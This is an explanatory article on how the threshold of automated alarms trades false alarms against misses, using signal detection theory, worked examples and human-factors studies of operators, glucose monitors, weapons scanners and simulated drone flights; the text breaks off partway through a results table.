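# Operator control over the threshold of automated alarms, and the trade-off between false alarms and misses

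## What a detector's threshold is and what moving it does

An automated alarm takes a measurement and sounds when the measurement crosses a set level, called the threshold. Smoke detectors, collision warnings in cars and heart monitors in hospitals all have a threshold, and users can change it on many such devices.

Take the continuous glucose monitor. People with diabetes wear a sensor that estimates their blood sugar every five minutes, and a phone or receiver sounds an alert when the estimate drops below a chosen level, because very low blood sugar can make a person lose consciousness. In Dexcom's *How do I adjust my G7 alert settings*, a help page for wearers of one such monitor, the company suggests raising the low alert, for example by 10 mg/dL (milligrams of sugar per decilitre), to get a warning before levels fall too far. It also tells wearers to consult their healthcare provider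 first. The earlier warning has a price. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviewed a version of this monitor, and the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* gives results from a trial with 130 adults: an alert level of 55 mg/dL produced 1,211 alerts, and a level of 70 produced 4,978. (Raising the number on a *low* alert lowers the threshold in the sense used from here on, since weaker evidence of danger is then enough to set it off.)

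One reason to let operators set an alarm's threshold is that they know the circumstances of use, which the manufacturer doesn't know when the device leaves the factory. *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*, by Botzer, Meyer and colleagues, mentions a cook making a stir-fry who would like a less sensitive smoke alarm, and children's intensive care units, where normal heart rates vary so much with age that one threshold for every patient could cause excessive alarms for some. But operators may choose badly. *The Intricacies of User Adjustments of Alerting Thresholds*, by Meyer and Sheridan, states that control benefits users only if they have the relevant information and can adjust the setting correctly. Which setting is correct depends on what a threshold can and can't change.

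### Two overlapping distributions

The standard account of a detector's threshold is signal detection theory, which engineers developed in the 1950s for electronic signals and psychologists then applied to human judgement. In this theory, each case the detector examines yields a single number, the strength of the evidence that an event is present. Events tend to give higher numbers than non-events, but the two ranges overlap. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates this with made-up figures for eye pressure as a sign of glaucoma, in which healthy eyes have pressures from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50. An eye with a reading of 45 must be diseased, but a reading of 25 could come from either kind of eye, so no cutoff will sort all such readings correctly.

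A detector with a threshold has four possible outcomes. When an event is present, the detector either sounds (a hit) or stays silent (a miss). When no event is present, it either sounds (a false alarm) or stays silent (a correct rejection).

The error rates depend partly on how much the two distributions overlap. The usual simplification is to treat both as bell curves, in the simplest case with the same spread (Koß, de la Cuesta-Ferrer and colleagues, 2024, *Reconciling Signal-Detection Models of Criterion Learning with the Generalized Matching Law*). The detector's sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is then the distance between the curves' centres in standard deviations. The detector is useless at d′ = 0, where the curves coincide, and by d′ = 4 they barely overlap.

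The example used throughout has d′ = 2. The curve for non-events is centred on 0 and the curve for events on 2, and each has a standard deviation of 1. The detector examines 1,000 cases, of which 50 are events, so the base rate is 5%.

| Threshold | Misses (of 50 events) | False alarms (of 950 non-events) | Share of alarms that are right | Share of silences that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 293 | 14% | 99.5% |
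| 1.0 | 8 | 151 | 22% | 99.0% |
| 2.0 | 25 | 22 | 54% | 97.4% |

The middle row is the easiest to check by hand. A threshold of 1.0 is one standard deviation above the centre of the non-events, and about 16% of a bell curve lies beyond that point, which gives 151 false alarms. The threshold is also one standard deviation below the centre of the events, so the detector misses about 16% of those, or 8. There are far more false alarms than misses at the same error rate because there are nineteen non-events for every event.

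Each further reduction in the threshold catches fewer extra events for each false alarm it adds. Lowering the threshold from 2.0 to 1.0 catches 17 more events and adds 129 false alarms, between seven and eight per extra event. Lowering it from 1.0 to 0.5 catches fewer than five more events and adds another 142 false alarms, roughly 31 per extra event.

### Moving along the curve, and moving the curve

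The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a detector's hit rate against its false alarm rate for every possible threshold. It rises from the bottom left corner, where the detector never sounds, to the top right, where it always sounds. In the example, the curve passes through a 50% hit rate with 2% false alarms, 84% with 16%, and 93% with 31%. Changing the threshold only moves the detector along this curve, and getting a higher curve requires a better detector, one whose distributions overlap less.

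Swets and colleagues give an example from breast cancer screening. A radiologist who acts whenever the chance of cancer is at least 5% might catch 80 of every 100 cancers and wrongly flag 20 of every 100 healthy women. A second radiologist who acts at 2% might catch 95 and wrongly flag 50. On the equal-spread assumption, d′ is 1.68 for the first and 1.64 for the second, so they are about equally good at reading mammograms. The second catches more cancers because they require less evidence before acting, but a hospital that looked only at cancers found would conclude that they were better at reading mammograms.

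A common measure of the height of the whole curve is the area under it, which runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect detector. The area is the chance that the detector gives a randomly picked event a higher number than a randomly picked non-event. For d′ = 2 it is about 0.92, whatever the threshold.

Device makers sometimes label the threshold control "sensitivity", which is misleading because the control does not change d′. The Evolv Express, a walk-through weapons scanner that many American schools use, has sensitivity settings that the end user can adjust, NBC Chicago reported. The Intercept's *AI Tries (and Fails) to Detect Weapons in Schools* (2023) reports that the scanners in Utica, New York, twice failed to detect a police officer's revolver, and that Evolv told the school authorities to raise the setting to its highest level. A scanner then flagged a seven-year-old's lunch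 box as a bomb. Later that month, a student walked through with a hunting knife without setting off an alarm and stabbed another student. The FTC (the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency) describes what appears to be the same case in its complaint against the company, but alleges that officials raised the setting after the stabbing and that a 50% false alarm rate followed. Neither account includes a controlled test. Still, a scanner that flags a lunch box and passes a knife has ranked the lunch box as the more likely weapon, so no threshold would catch the knife without also flagging the lunch box.

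### Base rates and predictive values

A detector's hit rate is the share of real threats that set it off, and its false alarm rate is the share of harmless items that do. The person who hears an alarm needs to know how likely it is to be real. *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf* (Cazares, 2017) calls these the developer's view and the operator's view, and uses an imaginary cargo scanner to show how much they can differ. The scanner examines 10,100 items, 100 of which contain a bomb. It catches 90 of the bombs and sounds falsely for 5% of the 10,000 harmless items, or 500 of them. Those rates look good on a test report, but only 90 of the 590 alarms the operator hears, about 15%, are real.

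That 15% is the positive predictive value, the chance that an alarm is right. The negative predictive value is the chance that silence is right. With h for the hit rate, f for the false alarm rate and p for the base rate, the two are

positive predictive value = hp / [hp + f(1 − p)]

negative predictive value = (1 − f)(1 − p) / [(1 − f)(1 − p) + (1 − h)p]

Both contain p, the proportion of cases that are events, which depends on where the detector is used. If the example's detector stays at a threshold of 1.0 but is used where 500 in every 1,000 cases are events, 84% of its alarms are correct instead of 22%. Where 5 in every 1,000 are events, fewer than 3% are correct.

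This makes raw tallies of false alarms hard to interpret. The Intercept cites school records from Dorchester County, Maryland, with 250 false alarms for every real hit over one school year. That meant a lot of work for the staff who had to check the bags, but even a fairly good scanner could produce that ratio, because weapons in schools are rare. Judging the scanner would require its hit rate and the share of harmless bags that set it off. A high negative predictive value can also mislead. In the example, when the detector stays silent at a threshold of 2.0, it is right 97.4% of the time, but a detector that was switched off would be right 95% of the time.

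People use "false alarm rate" for two different fractions, the share of non-events that trigger an alarm (16% in the example at a setting of 1.0) and the share of alarms that are false (78% at the same setting). The FDA summary uses the second. For the glucose monitor, it gives 53% false alarms at an alert level of 55 mg/dL, 18% at 70 and 9% at 90. The share of low-glucose events that the monitor missed also falls, from 17% to 8% to 3%. Both figures can fall together because the trial counted an event whenever blood sugar fell below the alert level. Each alert level's figures therefore concern a different event, and dips below 90 are far more common than dips below 55. The trade-off remains for a wearer who worries about one fixed danger, such as blood sugar below 55. A higher alert level will miss fewer of those episodes but sound more often for dips that never reach 55.

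### The best threshold for a detector acting alone

To say which point on the curve is best, one has to put values on the four outcomes. Suppose for now that the detector acts alone, so that every alarm triggers the response and every silence means no response. (An operator who also looks at the evidence is a second detector, and one who has stopped listening to alarms is a different problem again.)

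Now lower the threshold very slightly. The few cases in the thin slice just below the old threshold set off alarms that they didn't before. Some of them are events, and each of those turns a miss into a hit, a gain of V_hit − V_miss. The rest are non-events, and each turns a correct rejection into a false alarm, a loss of V_CR − V_FA. Lowering the threshold pays for as long as the gains from the slice exceed the losses, and the best threshold is the point where they cancel. Botzer and colleagues give the resulting formula, which is standard in the field:

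β* = [(1 − p) / p] × [(V_CR − V_FA) / (V_hit − V_miss)]

Here β is the height of the event curve divided by the height of the non-event curve at the threshold, or how many times likelier a reading at the threshold is when an event is present than when none is. β* is its best value. It is higher when events are rarer or false alarms do more harm, and lower when misses do more harm. For two bell curves of equal spread, with non-events centred on 0, the best threshold is d′/2 + (ln β*)/d′, or 1 + ½ ln β* in the example.

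With a base rate of 5%, the first bracket equals 19. If both correct outcomes have a value of zero and a false alarm has a cost of 1, the only remaining variable is the cost of a miss.

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | β* | Best threshold | Misses | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 8 | 157 | 21% |
| 5 | 3.8 | 1.67 | 18 | 45 | 41% |
| 1 | 19 | 2.47 | 34 | 6 | 71% |

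In the bottom row, where the two errors are equally bad, the best setting misses two thirds of the events. It is still the best because it produces only 40 errors in 1,000 cases, while a setting of 1.0, halfway between the curves, produces 159. In the top row, nearly four alarms in five are false even though the threshold is where it should be, so a high proportion of false alarms doesn't show that the threshold was badly chosen.

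The formula can also be read as a threshold on probability. If the detector can convert its evidence into a probability that an event is present, it should sound whenever that probability exceeds 1/(1 + k), where a miss is k times as bad as a false alarm. The threshold is just under 5% for k = 20, about 17% for k = 5, and 50% for k = 1. It doesn't depend on the base rate, because the probability already takes the base rate into account. Most alarms work on raw measurements, however, and their thresholds have to change when the base rate does.

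Using only half of the formula can more than double the harm from errors. Botzer and colleagues describe two simpler rules from the literature, one that uses only the base rate and one that uses only the payoffs. Suppose a miss is as bad as 20 false alarms. The base-rate rule puts the threshold at 2.47, and its errors do as much harm as 688 false alarms. The payoff rule treats events and non-events as equally common and puts the threshold at about −0.50. Its harm is 663, nearly all of it from false alarms. Using both halves of the formula brings the harm down to 309. The base-rate rule does the most harm of the three even though it makes the fewest errors. *"Utilizing" Signal Detection Theory* (Lynn and Barrett, 2014) makes the general point that when one kind of error is worse than the other, the setting with the most correct answers and the setting with the most value can differ.

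They also point out that the best threshold depends on d′, even though sensitivity and threshold are separate things. Suppose the example's detector were poorer, with d′ = 1, and a miss cost 5. The formula then gives a threshold of 1.84, at which the detector misses 40 of the 50 events and raises 32 false alarms. The total cost is 231, compared with 250 for having no detector at all. When the evidence is weak and events are rare, the best policy is to ignore nearly everything short of an extreme reading, and the detector provides little benefit.

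### Why "minimise misses" is not an instruction

Managers and regulators often set a single goal for an alarm. Where lives are at stake, the natural goal is to "minimise misses". Taken literally, this means lowering the threshold until everything sets off the alarm. In the example, that gives no misses, 950 false alarms and a positive predictive value of 5%. This value is the same as the base rate, so the operator learns nothing from hearing the alarm. Taken just as literally, "minimise false alarms" means raising the threshold until the alarm never sounds, so all 50 events are missed.

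"Minimise misses" and "minimise false alarms" can each name a priority, but neither specifies how much of the other error is acceptable, which is what determines the threshold. The formula expresses this as a ratio of costs, while engineers often set a cap instead. *Detection Threshold for Sonar*, a page from the underwater-sound education project DOSITS, explains that the usual practice in sonar is to fix an acceptable probability of false alarm and then get as many detections as possible, and so as few misses, within that limit. This rule is called the Neyman-Pearson criterion.

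A cap on the false-alarm rate is attractive because the operator doesn't have to state how many false alarms a miss is worth, but the cap still implies a value. If the example's operator allows false alarms on at most 5% of non-events, the threshold is 1.64 and the detector misses 18 events. Working backwards through the formula, that threshold implies that a miss is worth a little over five false alarms. If the base rate were 1% instead of 5%, the same cap would give the same threshold, but the implied value of a miss would rise to about 27 false alarms.

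## The best threshold when a person acts on the alarm

The formula for the best threshold assumed that every alarm triggers the response, but in many workplaces a person checks the alarm first. A nurse looks at the patient before calling for help, and a guard opens the bag before evacuating the building. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analysed this arrangement in settings such as automated factories, cockpits and power-plant control rooms. They modelled the detector and the person as one combined detector whose two parts receive noisy, partly overlapping information. In their analysis, the pair does not perform best at the threshold designers usually choose, which is the one that gives the detector alone the best hit and false alarm rates.

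A simple case shows why. Suppose a miss costs 20 times as much as a needless response. The example's detector, working alone, then does best at a threshold of 0.97. Suppose also that an operator inspects every case that sets off the alarm, always discovers the truth, and ignores all other cases. False alarms no longer trigger the response, but every alarm, real or false, requires an inspection. If an inspection costs c times as much as a needless response, the formula becomes β* = 19c/(20 − c).

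| Cost of an inspection, in needless responses | Best threshold | Misses (of 50 events) | False alarms (of 950 non-events) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.17 | 1 | 541 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 8 | 151 |
| 5 | 1.92 | 23 | 26 |

If checking an alarm barely disrupts the operator's other work, the detector should flag more than half of all cases. If each check pulls a busy operator away from other important work, the detector should leave nearly half of the real events unflagged. The detector and the harm done by a miss are the same in all three rows, and only the operator's situation differs. Sorkin and Woods likewise concluded that a system can gain a lot when its designers account for the operator's workload in setting the threshold.

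The top row also assumes that the operator inspects the 541st false alarm as carefully as the first. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (2007), Wickens and Colcombe note that designers typically set thresholds low to guard against misses. They read Sorkin and Woods as showing that a person with a detector may outperform a person alone only when the detector's false alarm rate is fairly low. The limits on a person's time and attention are therefore a reason to raise the threshold, even though having that person check alarms is a reason to lower it.

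### When to act on an alarm, and when to act on silence

Take an operator who has no evidence except the detector, such as a technician in a control room far from the machine. Let q be the probability that an event is present, given what the detector has just done. Responding has an expected value of qV_hit + (1 − q)V_FA, and not responding has an expected value of qV_miss + (1 − q)V_CR. (The four values now describe the operator's response, so V_FA is the value of responding when nothing is wrong.) Responding is better when

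q / (1 − q) > (V_CR − V_FA) / (V_hit − V_miss)

If a miss is k times as bad as a needless response, the person does best to respond whenever q, the probability that there is a real problem, exceeds 1/(1 + k), the cutoff from the previous section. The value of q is the positive predictive value after an alarm and one minus the negative predictive value after silence.

If a miss does as much harm as five needless responses, the operator should respond whenever the chance of an event is above 17%. At a threshold of 1.0, 22% of the example's alarms are right, so the operator should respond to all of them. The remaining errors do as much harm as 190 needless responses per 1,000 cases, compared with 250 if the operator ignores every alarm. If a manager lowers the threshold to 0.5 to catch a few more events, only 14% of alarms are right. Responding to all of them would do as much harm as 310 needless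 responses per 1,000 cases, so the operator does better to ignore them. The detector catches more events at the lower threshold but no longer helps this operator, who isn't being careless in ignoring it.

The same rule applies when the alarm is silent. If a miss is as bad as 20 needless responses, the operator should act whenever the chance of an event is above about 4.8%. The base rate is 5%, so without a detector the operator should take precautions every time. The detector therefore helps only when it stays silent, since the operator would have acted anyway. After silence, the chance of an event is 1% at a threshold of 1.0 and 2.6% at 2.0, low enough to skip the precautions. At thresholds above about 3.6, the chance is still above 4.8% after silence, so the operator should take precautions even then.

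A detector therefore helps an operator who has no other evidence only if the operator should act differently after an alarm than after silence. This requires one of the two probabilities to be above 1/(1 + k) and the other below it. Both probabilities depend on the detector's threshold.

### A person who also looks at the evidence

Most operators have some evidence besides the alarm. A pilot can look out of the window, and a baggage screener can look at the X-ray image. The contingent criterion model, which Robinson and Sorkin published in 1985, is the standard account of how such a person should use an alarm. The person also has a threshold, called the cutoff here to distinguish it from the detector's. An ideal operator uses a low cutoff after an alarm, when weak evidence is enough, and a high one when there is no alarm.

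Meyer and Kuchar (2021), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, derive both from the formula for a lone detector. The alarm has changed the probability of an event, so the new probability replaces the base rate. With h and f for the detector's hit and false alarm rates, and β* for the best cutoff of a person without a detector, this gives

β after an alarm = β* × f / h

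β after silence = β* × (1 − f) / (1 − h)

The derivation assumes that the person and the detector make errors independently, so when one is wrong about a case, the other is no more likely to be wrong about it.

In the running example, where a miss is as bad as 20 needless responses, β* is 0.95. At a detector threshold of 1.0, the operator's cutoffs are a β of about 0.18 after an alarm and 5.0 after silence. The operator should therefore respond after an alarm even if the reading is five times likelier to come from a non-event, but after silence only if it is at least five times likelier to come from an event. Raising the threshold to 2.0 lowers the cutoffs to about 0.04 and 1.9. An alarm is then such strong evidence that almost nothing the operator sees should overrule it, while silence is weak enough evidence that moderate signs of trouble should outweigh it.

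Moving the threshold also changes the operator's job. Suppose the operator's d′ is 1 and the detector's is 2. At a threshold of 1.0, the ideal operator helps mostly by checking alarms, overruling about 17 of the 151 false alarms and intervening in only about 15 of the 807 cases where the detector is silent. At 2.0, the operator helps mostly by watching while the detector is silent. The ideal operator then accepts practically every alarm but responds in about 133 of the 953 silent cases, and catches 11 of the 25 events that the detector missed.

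Meyer and Kuchar note that the ratio of the two cutoffs, expressed as βs, depends only on the detector. In the example, the ratio is 28 at a threshold of 1.0 and 43 at 2.0, whatever the base rate, the costs or the operator's skill. Both cutoffs therefore move up or down together when costs or the base rate change, but the operator needs a new pair when the detector's threshold changes. An operator who has learned the right cutoffs for 1.0 and keeps them after someone moves the threshold to 2.0 does harm equal to 476 needless responses, compared with 417 for one who adjusts.

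### How much the pair can achieve

Even an ideal operator gains less from a detector than one might expect. If the operator could see the detector's full reading and gave it the right weight, the pair's sensitivity would be

d′ of the pair = √(d′² of the person + d′² of the detector)

For a person with a d′ of 1 and a detector with a d′ of 2, this ceiling is √5, or about 2.24. A detector that only sounds or stays silent can't reach the ceiling, because the operator can't tell a reading that barely crossed the threshold from one far beyond it.

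To find out how much a two-state detector loses, Meyer and Kuchar worked out the ideal operator's cutoffs for one detector threshold after another and kept the threshold that gave the pair the highest d′. They repeated this for many combinations of person and detector and found a formula that fits the results closely:

d′ of the pair ≈ √(d′² of the person + d′² of the detector − 0.3 × d′ of the person × d′ of the detector)

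For an operator with a d′ of 1 and a detector with a d′ of 2, the formula gives a combined d′ of 2.10. Direct computation gives about 2.06, so a perfectly rational operator adds almost nothing to this detector. The gain is larger when both have a d′ of 1, where their combined d′ is about 1.3. If the operator's d′ is still 1 but the detector's is only 0.5, the combined d′ is about 1.08.

The approximation holds only when the detector's threshold is well chosen for the pair, as the supplement *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions* notes. Moving the threshold changes the pair's d′, even though the detector's d′ stays the same. In the example, the ideal pair has a d′ of 2.05 at a threshold of 1.0 and only 1.63 at 2.0.

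Meyer and Kuchar then asked what happens when the operator gives the alarm the wrong weight. They measured trust as the gap between the operator's two cutoffs, divided by the ideal gap. An operator who trusts a detector half as sensitive as they are too much can do worse than if they had worked alone. If the detector is three times as sensitive as the operator, too little trust makes the pair do worse than the detector alone. In both cases only a narrow range of trust brings any benefit, and the largest possible benefit is small. When person and detector are about equally good, misplaced trust loses the benefit but does little damage.

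Assuming independent errors can overstate the possible benefit of a detector, because a person and a detector often look at the same evidence and make the same mistakes. But a detector can also help in ways that d′ doesn't measure, such as saving effort or helping the operator follow what is going on.

### How far people fall short

Real operators move their cutoffs in the right direction but usually not far enough, which psychologists call "sluggish beta". Meyer and Kuchar trace it through laboratory studies from the 1960s onwards and applied studies of factory inspection, dental X-rays and military target detection. It affects how people use alarms as well as their unaided judgements. People give good detectors too little weight, and they keep responding to warnings that are unrelated to the state of the system.

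How much this hurts performance depends on whether the person or the alarm is better at the task. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) had 60 students act as quality inspectors. Each student judged whether an item was defective from the length of a rectangle, with the help of a red or green light from an imperfect classifier. The experimenters set d′ to either 1 or 2.3 for both the student and the classifier, and they controlled the student's d′ by changing how much the two sets of rectangles overlapped. When the student had a d′ of 2.3 and the classifier 1, the gap between the student's cutoffs under the red and green lights averaged 0.7 standard deviations, which was exactly right. When the student had 1 and the classifier 2.3, the gap should have been 3.9 but was only 2.0. Those pairs reached a d′ of 2.0, below the classifier's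 own 2.3, so the students would have done better to ignore the rectangles and follow the light.

Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, found much the same with a more accurate detector. In three experiments with about 40 people each, participants judged whether a pattern of random dots was mostly blue or mostly orange. The split was 52% to 48%, so the difference was hard to see. A detector with a d′ of 3 gave its answer first, and the instructions gave its accuracy as 93%. With its help, participants were right about 90% of the time, so they would have done better by always following it.

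The detector raised participants' d′ by 0.54 on average. Their d′ would have been another 0.69 higher with the ideal contingent criterion strategy, or another 0.29 higher if each decision had been left to the more sensitive partner. Participants did do better than they would have by tossing a coin whenever they and the detector disagreed. They adjusted their cutoffs about half as much as they should have. Measured from the midpoint between the two curves, their cutoffs were at −0.54 after one verdict and 0.60 after the other, while the best positions were −1.19 and 1.19. Awarding points for correct answers in one of the experiments made no clear difference.

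These results may have arisen because participants moved their cutoffs too little, or because they followed the detector on some trials and trusted their own eyes on the rest, without weighing the two together. Only the first explanation implies that participants are more likely to overrule the detector when their own evidence is strong. Both explanations fitted Bartlett and McCarley's data equally well. The researchers leaned towards the first, partly because the second fitted best only if the rate of following the detector varied from person to person with no common tendency.

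In *Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection*, Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues (2023) later had participants classify numerical readings at two levels of difficulty. The best-fitting model was a mixture in which people sometimes shift their cutoffs too little and sometimes just defer to the automation.

People use the most reliable detectors least efficiently. *Leaving money on the table* (2025) reports an experiment in which 127 people did a detection task with and without the help of a detector. The difficulty of the task and the reliability of the detector varied between participants. Performance with the detector was below the optimum throughout, and furthest below it when the detector was most reliable and when the task was hardest. The paper attributes this to people not depending more on the detector when it is more reliable or the task is harder.

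In the contingent criterion model, if events and non-events are equally common and the two errors equally bad, the best β for a person without help is 1. After an alarm, the best β falls to 0.67 if the detector is right 60% of the time, 0.18 if it is right 85% of the time, and 0.04 if it is right 96% of the time. A person who always moves the cutoff a little will therefore be nearly right with the 60% detector but far off with the 96% one. This fits the results of *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (2018), a doctoral thesis that compared detectors of these three reliabilities. Participants came close to the optimum with the least reliable detector, but only because the best strategy with a nearly useless detector is to ignore it.

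Most of this evidence comes from short sessions with abstract stimuli, so it may not apply to practised professionals. But more realistic material alone doesn't seem to improve performance. In *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2021), people searching simulated baggage fell further short of the optimum than people in the abstract tasks.

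### What the shortfall does to the best threshold

The table uses the running example to show what this means for the setting. It gives the harm from errors per 1,000 cases, measured in needless responses, when a miss does as much harm as 20 needless responses. The operator has a d′ of 1. In the bottom row, the operator makes half the ideal adjustment after each alarm and each silence, roughly as Bartlett and McCarley's participants did.

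| Who decides | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 1.0 | Threshold 1.5 | Threshold 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 360 | 309 | 372 | 522 |
| Detector with an ideal operator | 330 | 296 | 335 | 417 |
| Detector with an operator who half-adjusts | 368 | 345 | 373 | 436 |

The best of these four settings is 1.0 in every row, but much less depends on it in the bottom one. Moving the threshold from 1.0 to 2.0 adds 213 to the harm when the detector acts alone and only 91 when the half-adjusting operator makes the decisions. This operator makes things worse when someone has set the threshold well and better when someone has set it badly. An organisation that tested the pair only at 2.0 would conclude that its operators were a valuable safeguard, when a change of setting and no operator at all would have done less harm. (This counts errors only. It leaves aside the other reasons for keeping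 a person in charge.)

The best threshold moves when the costs are less evenly balanced against the base rate. If a miss is no worse than a needless response, the detector alone does best at 2.47. With an ideal operator, the best threshold falls to about 2.2, because the operator can reject some of the extra false alarms. With an operator who half-adjusts, it rises back to about 2.4. That operator gives alarms too little weight and overrules around 70% of the real ones even at that setting, so an alarm needs stronger evidence to have any effect. The differences in harm are small. For the ideal operator, the harm at 2.2 and at 2.47 differs by the equivalent of less than one needless response per 1,000 cases.

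If people defer to the detector on some cases and decide alone on the rest, the best threshold for the pair is the best threshold for the detector alone. The threshold affects only the cases where they defer, and in those cases the pair's decision is the detector's decision. Tikhomirov and colleagues found that people mix deferring with weak adjustment, so designers who tune a detector for an operator who combines evidence perfectly will tend to move the threshold too far from the detector's own best setting.

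That applies only to the part of Sorkin and Woods's argument about combining evidence. It doesn't apply to the cost of the operator's time, which moved the best threshold in the inspection example from −0.17 to 1.92 even though the operator never made a mistake.

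## What false alarms and misses cost through the operator's behaviour

The calculations so far treated the operator's habits as fixed. Some of the imaginary operators adjusted fully to each alarm and others only halfway, but none of them began to work differently because the last ten alarms were false. After many false alarms, real operators respond to the next one late or not at all. After a few misses, they start watching the equipment themselves, which takes time from their other work. Moving the threshold changes how often operators experience false alarms and misses, so its full effect includes the habits they form as a result.

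### Compliance and reliance

In papers published in 2001 and 2004, Joachim Meyer, a researcher in industrial engineering, distinguished two ways of depending on an alarm: compliance, which means acting when it sounds, and reliance, which means taking no precaution while it is silent. A driver who brakes at a collision warning is complying with it, and one who glances down at the radio because the warning is silent is relying on it.

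*Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005) describes how compliance and reliance affect a pilot's attention. A fully compliant pilot drops other tasks and turns to the problem as soon as the alarm sounds. While the alarm is silent, a fully reliant pilot never looks at the instruments it monitors, and so has more attention for everything else.

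In Meyer's model, false alarms weaken compliance because they make it less likely that an alarm indicates a real problem, and misses weaken reliance because they make it less likely that silence means there is none. If each error affected only its own kind of dependence, false alarms would harm the task that the alarm supports, because operators would respond to real problems more slowly or less often. Misses would harm the operator's other tasks, because checking the instruments takes time and attention away from them. To measure both effects, most experiments on the model give participants two or more tasks at once and an alarm for one of them.

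Researchers call the loss of compliance the cry wolf effect, after the fable of the shepherd boy whose neighbours stop coming when he shouts. Operators may respond more slowly or not at all.

The model doesn't clearly predict how lowering the threshold affects the operator's other tasks. Wickens and Colcombe point out two opposing effects. The detector misses fewer events, so the operator can stop watching the instruments, but it also sounds more often, and each alarm the operator checks interrupts the other tasks.

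### Why designers choose low thresholds

Designers of safety systems mostly accept false alarms in order to miss as few critical events as possible. In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) attribute the large number of false alarms in almost all safety-related workplaces to this fail-safe approach. Designers set the threshold so low that the slightest departure from normal sets off the alarm, and most alarms are false.

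A miss may mean an explosion or a collision, so accepting more false alarms to avoid misses makes sense if each one takes only a moment of the operator's attention. But calculations of the best threshold usually count each false alarm as a single needless response and leave out its effect on how the operator responds to the next alarm, which may be real. This matters most where false alarms are common. Wickens and Colcombe cite air traffic control systems in which well over half of the warnings of a conflict between two aircraft may be false.

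### Simulated drone flights

To compare false alarms and misses fairly, experimenters need detectors that are wrong equally often but differ in which error they mostly make. A detector's tendency towards one kind of error is its output bias. A low threshold makes a detector prone to false alarms, and a high one makes it prone to misses. Most of these experiments simulate the detector with a script that fixes which alarms will be false and which events will trigger no alarm.

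*Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control* (Dixon and Wickens, 2006) reports two experiments of this kind with 32 and 24 participants, some of them licensed pilots. Participants flew a simulated drone through a series of mission legs, searched for targets and monitored the drone's systems for failures with the help of an alarm. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024), a doctoral dissertation, reports that the alarm made either five false alarms or five misses alongside ten correct detections, which the experimenters counted as 67% reliability. With the unreliable alarms, false alarms were associated with poorer detection of system failures, and misses with poorer performance on the other tasks. Dixon and Wickens concluded that the two effects were relatively independent, as the model predicts.

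Wickens and colleagues used a similar simulation and also tracked where the pilots looked. Their 39 student pilots flew a drone to a series of locations, searched a camera picture for small camouflaged targets along the way, and watched a set of gauges for failures. Ten failures occurred, each lasting 30 seconds. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm gave three false alarms and one miss, and a fourth group's gave one false alarm and three misses. The researchers told pilots whether their alarm was more prone to false alarms or misses, but not how often it was wrong.

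| | No alarm | Perfect alarm | False-alarm-prone | Miss-prone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of looking time spent on the gauges | 13% | 6% | 11% | 19% |
| Share of looking time spent on the camera picture | 50% | 59% | 56% | 46% |
| Camouflaged targets found, in quiet periods | 89% | 82% | 75% | 61% |
| Delay before first look at the gauges, in busy periods | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4 s |
| Failures detected, in busy periods | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |

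(The delay runs from the alarm, or from the failure itself in the group without an alarm. The looking times come from quiet periods.)

Most of the results fit the model. Pilots with the miss-prone alarm responded to it as fast as pilots with the perfect one, but they watched the gauges more and the camera picture less. Pilots with the false-alarm-prone alarm took 16 seconds to look at the gauges after it sounded, then about seven more to confirm the failure was real.

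In busy periods, both imperfect alarms were worse than no alarm. Pilots without an alarm caught 92% of the failures, while pilots with the false-alarm-prone alarm caught 42%, although it sounded for nearly every failure. Pilots with the miss-prone alarm had to look at the gauges more than pilots without an alarm, and still detected fewer failures. The percentages are uncertain, since each group had about ten pilots and only some of the ten failures came at busy moments. The differences in targets found were only marginally significant.

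Pilots whose alarm was prone to false alarms spent 11% of their time watching the gauges, about as much as pilots with no alarm. This result doesn't fit the others, because the alarm sounded for nearly every failure and so gave them little reason to watch the gauges while it was silent. Wickens and colleagues suggest that false alarms may have made the pilots suspicious of the whole system, even when it was silent.

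### False alarms that damage both

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) designed a stronger test of that suspicion in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, a technical report for the US Army. (*Human Factors* published the study in 2007.) The earlier drone experiments had given each pilot only a few errors and measured the other tasks coarsely. In this study, each participant received 32 errors of one kind and none of the other, and the experimenters measured the second task continuously.

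The 32 students used a joystick to keep a drifting ball on target while watching a gauge. A yellow bar on the gauge showed thousands and a needle showed hundreds, and the students had to add the two and check whether the total was within a permitted range that changed every 30 seconds. A spoken alarm was meant to announce when the value left the range, a failure that occurred in 40 of the 80 trials. The false-alarm-prone alarm caught all 40 failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40 normal trials. The miss-prone alarm never sounded falsely but caught only 8 of the 40 failures. Both alarms were right in 60% of trials, and the experimenters told the students whether their alarm was prone to false alarms or to misses.

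| | No alarm | Perfect alarm | False-alarm-prone | Miss-prone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students' sensitivity to failures (d′) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Response time, all failures | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |
| Response time, failures with an alarm | none | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |

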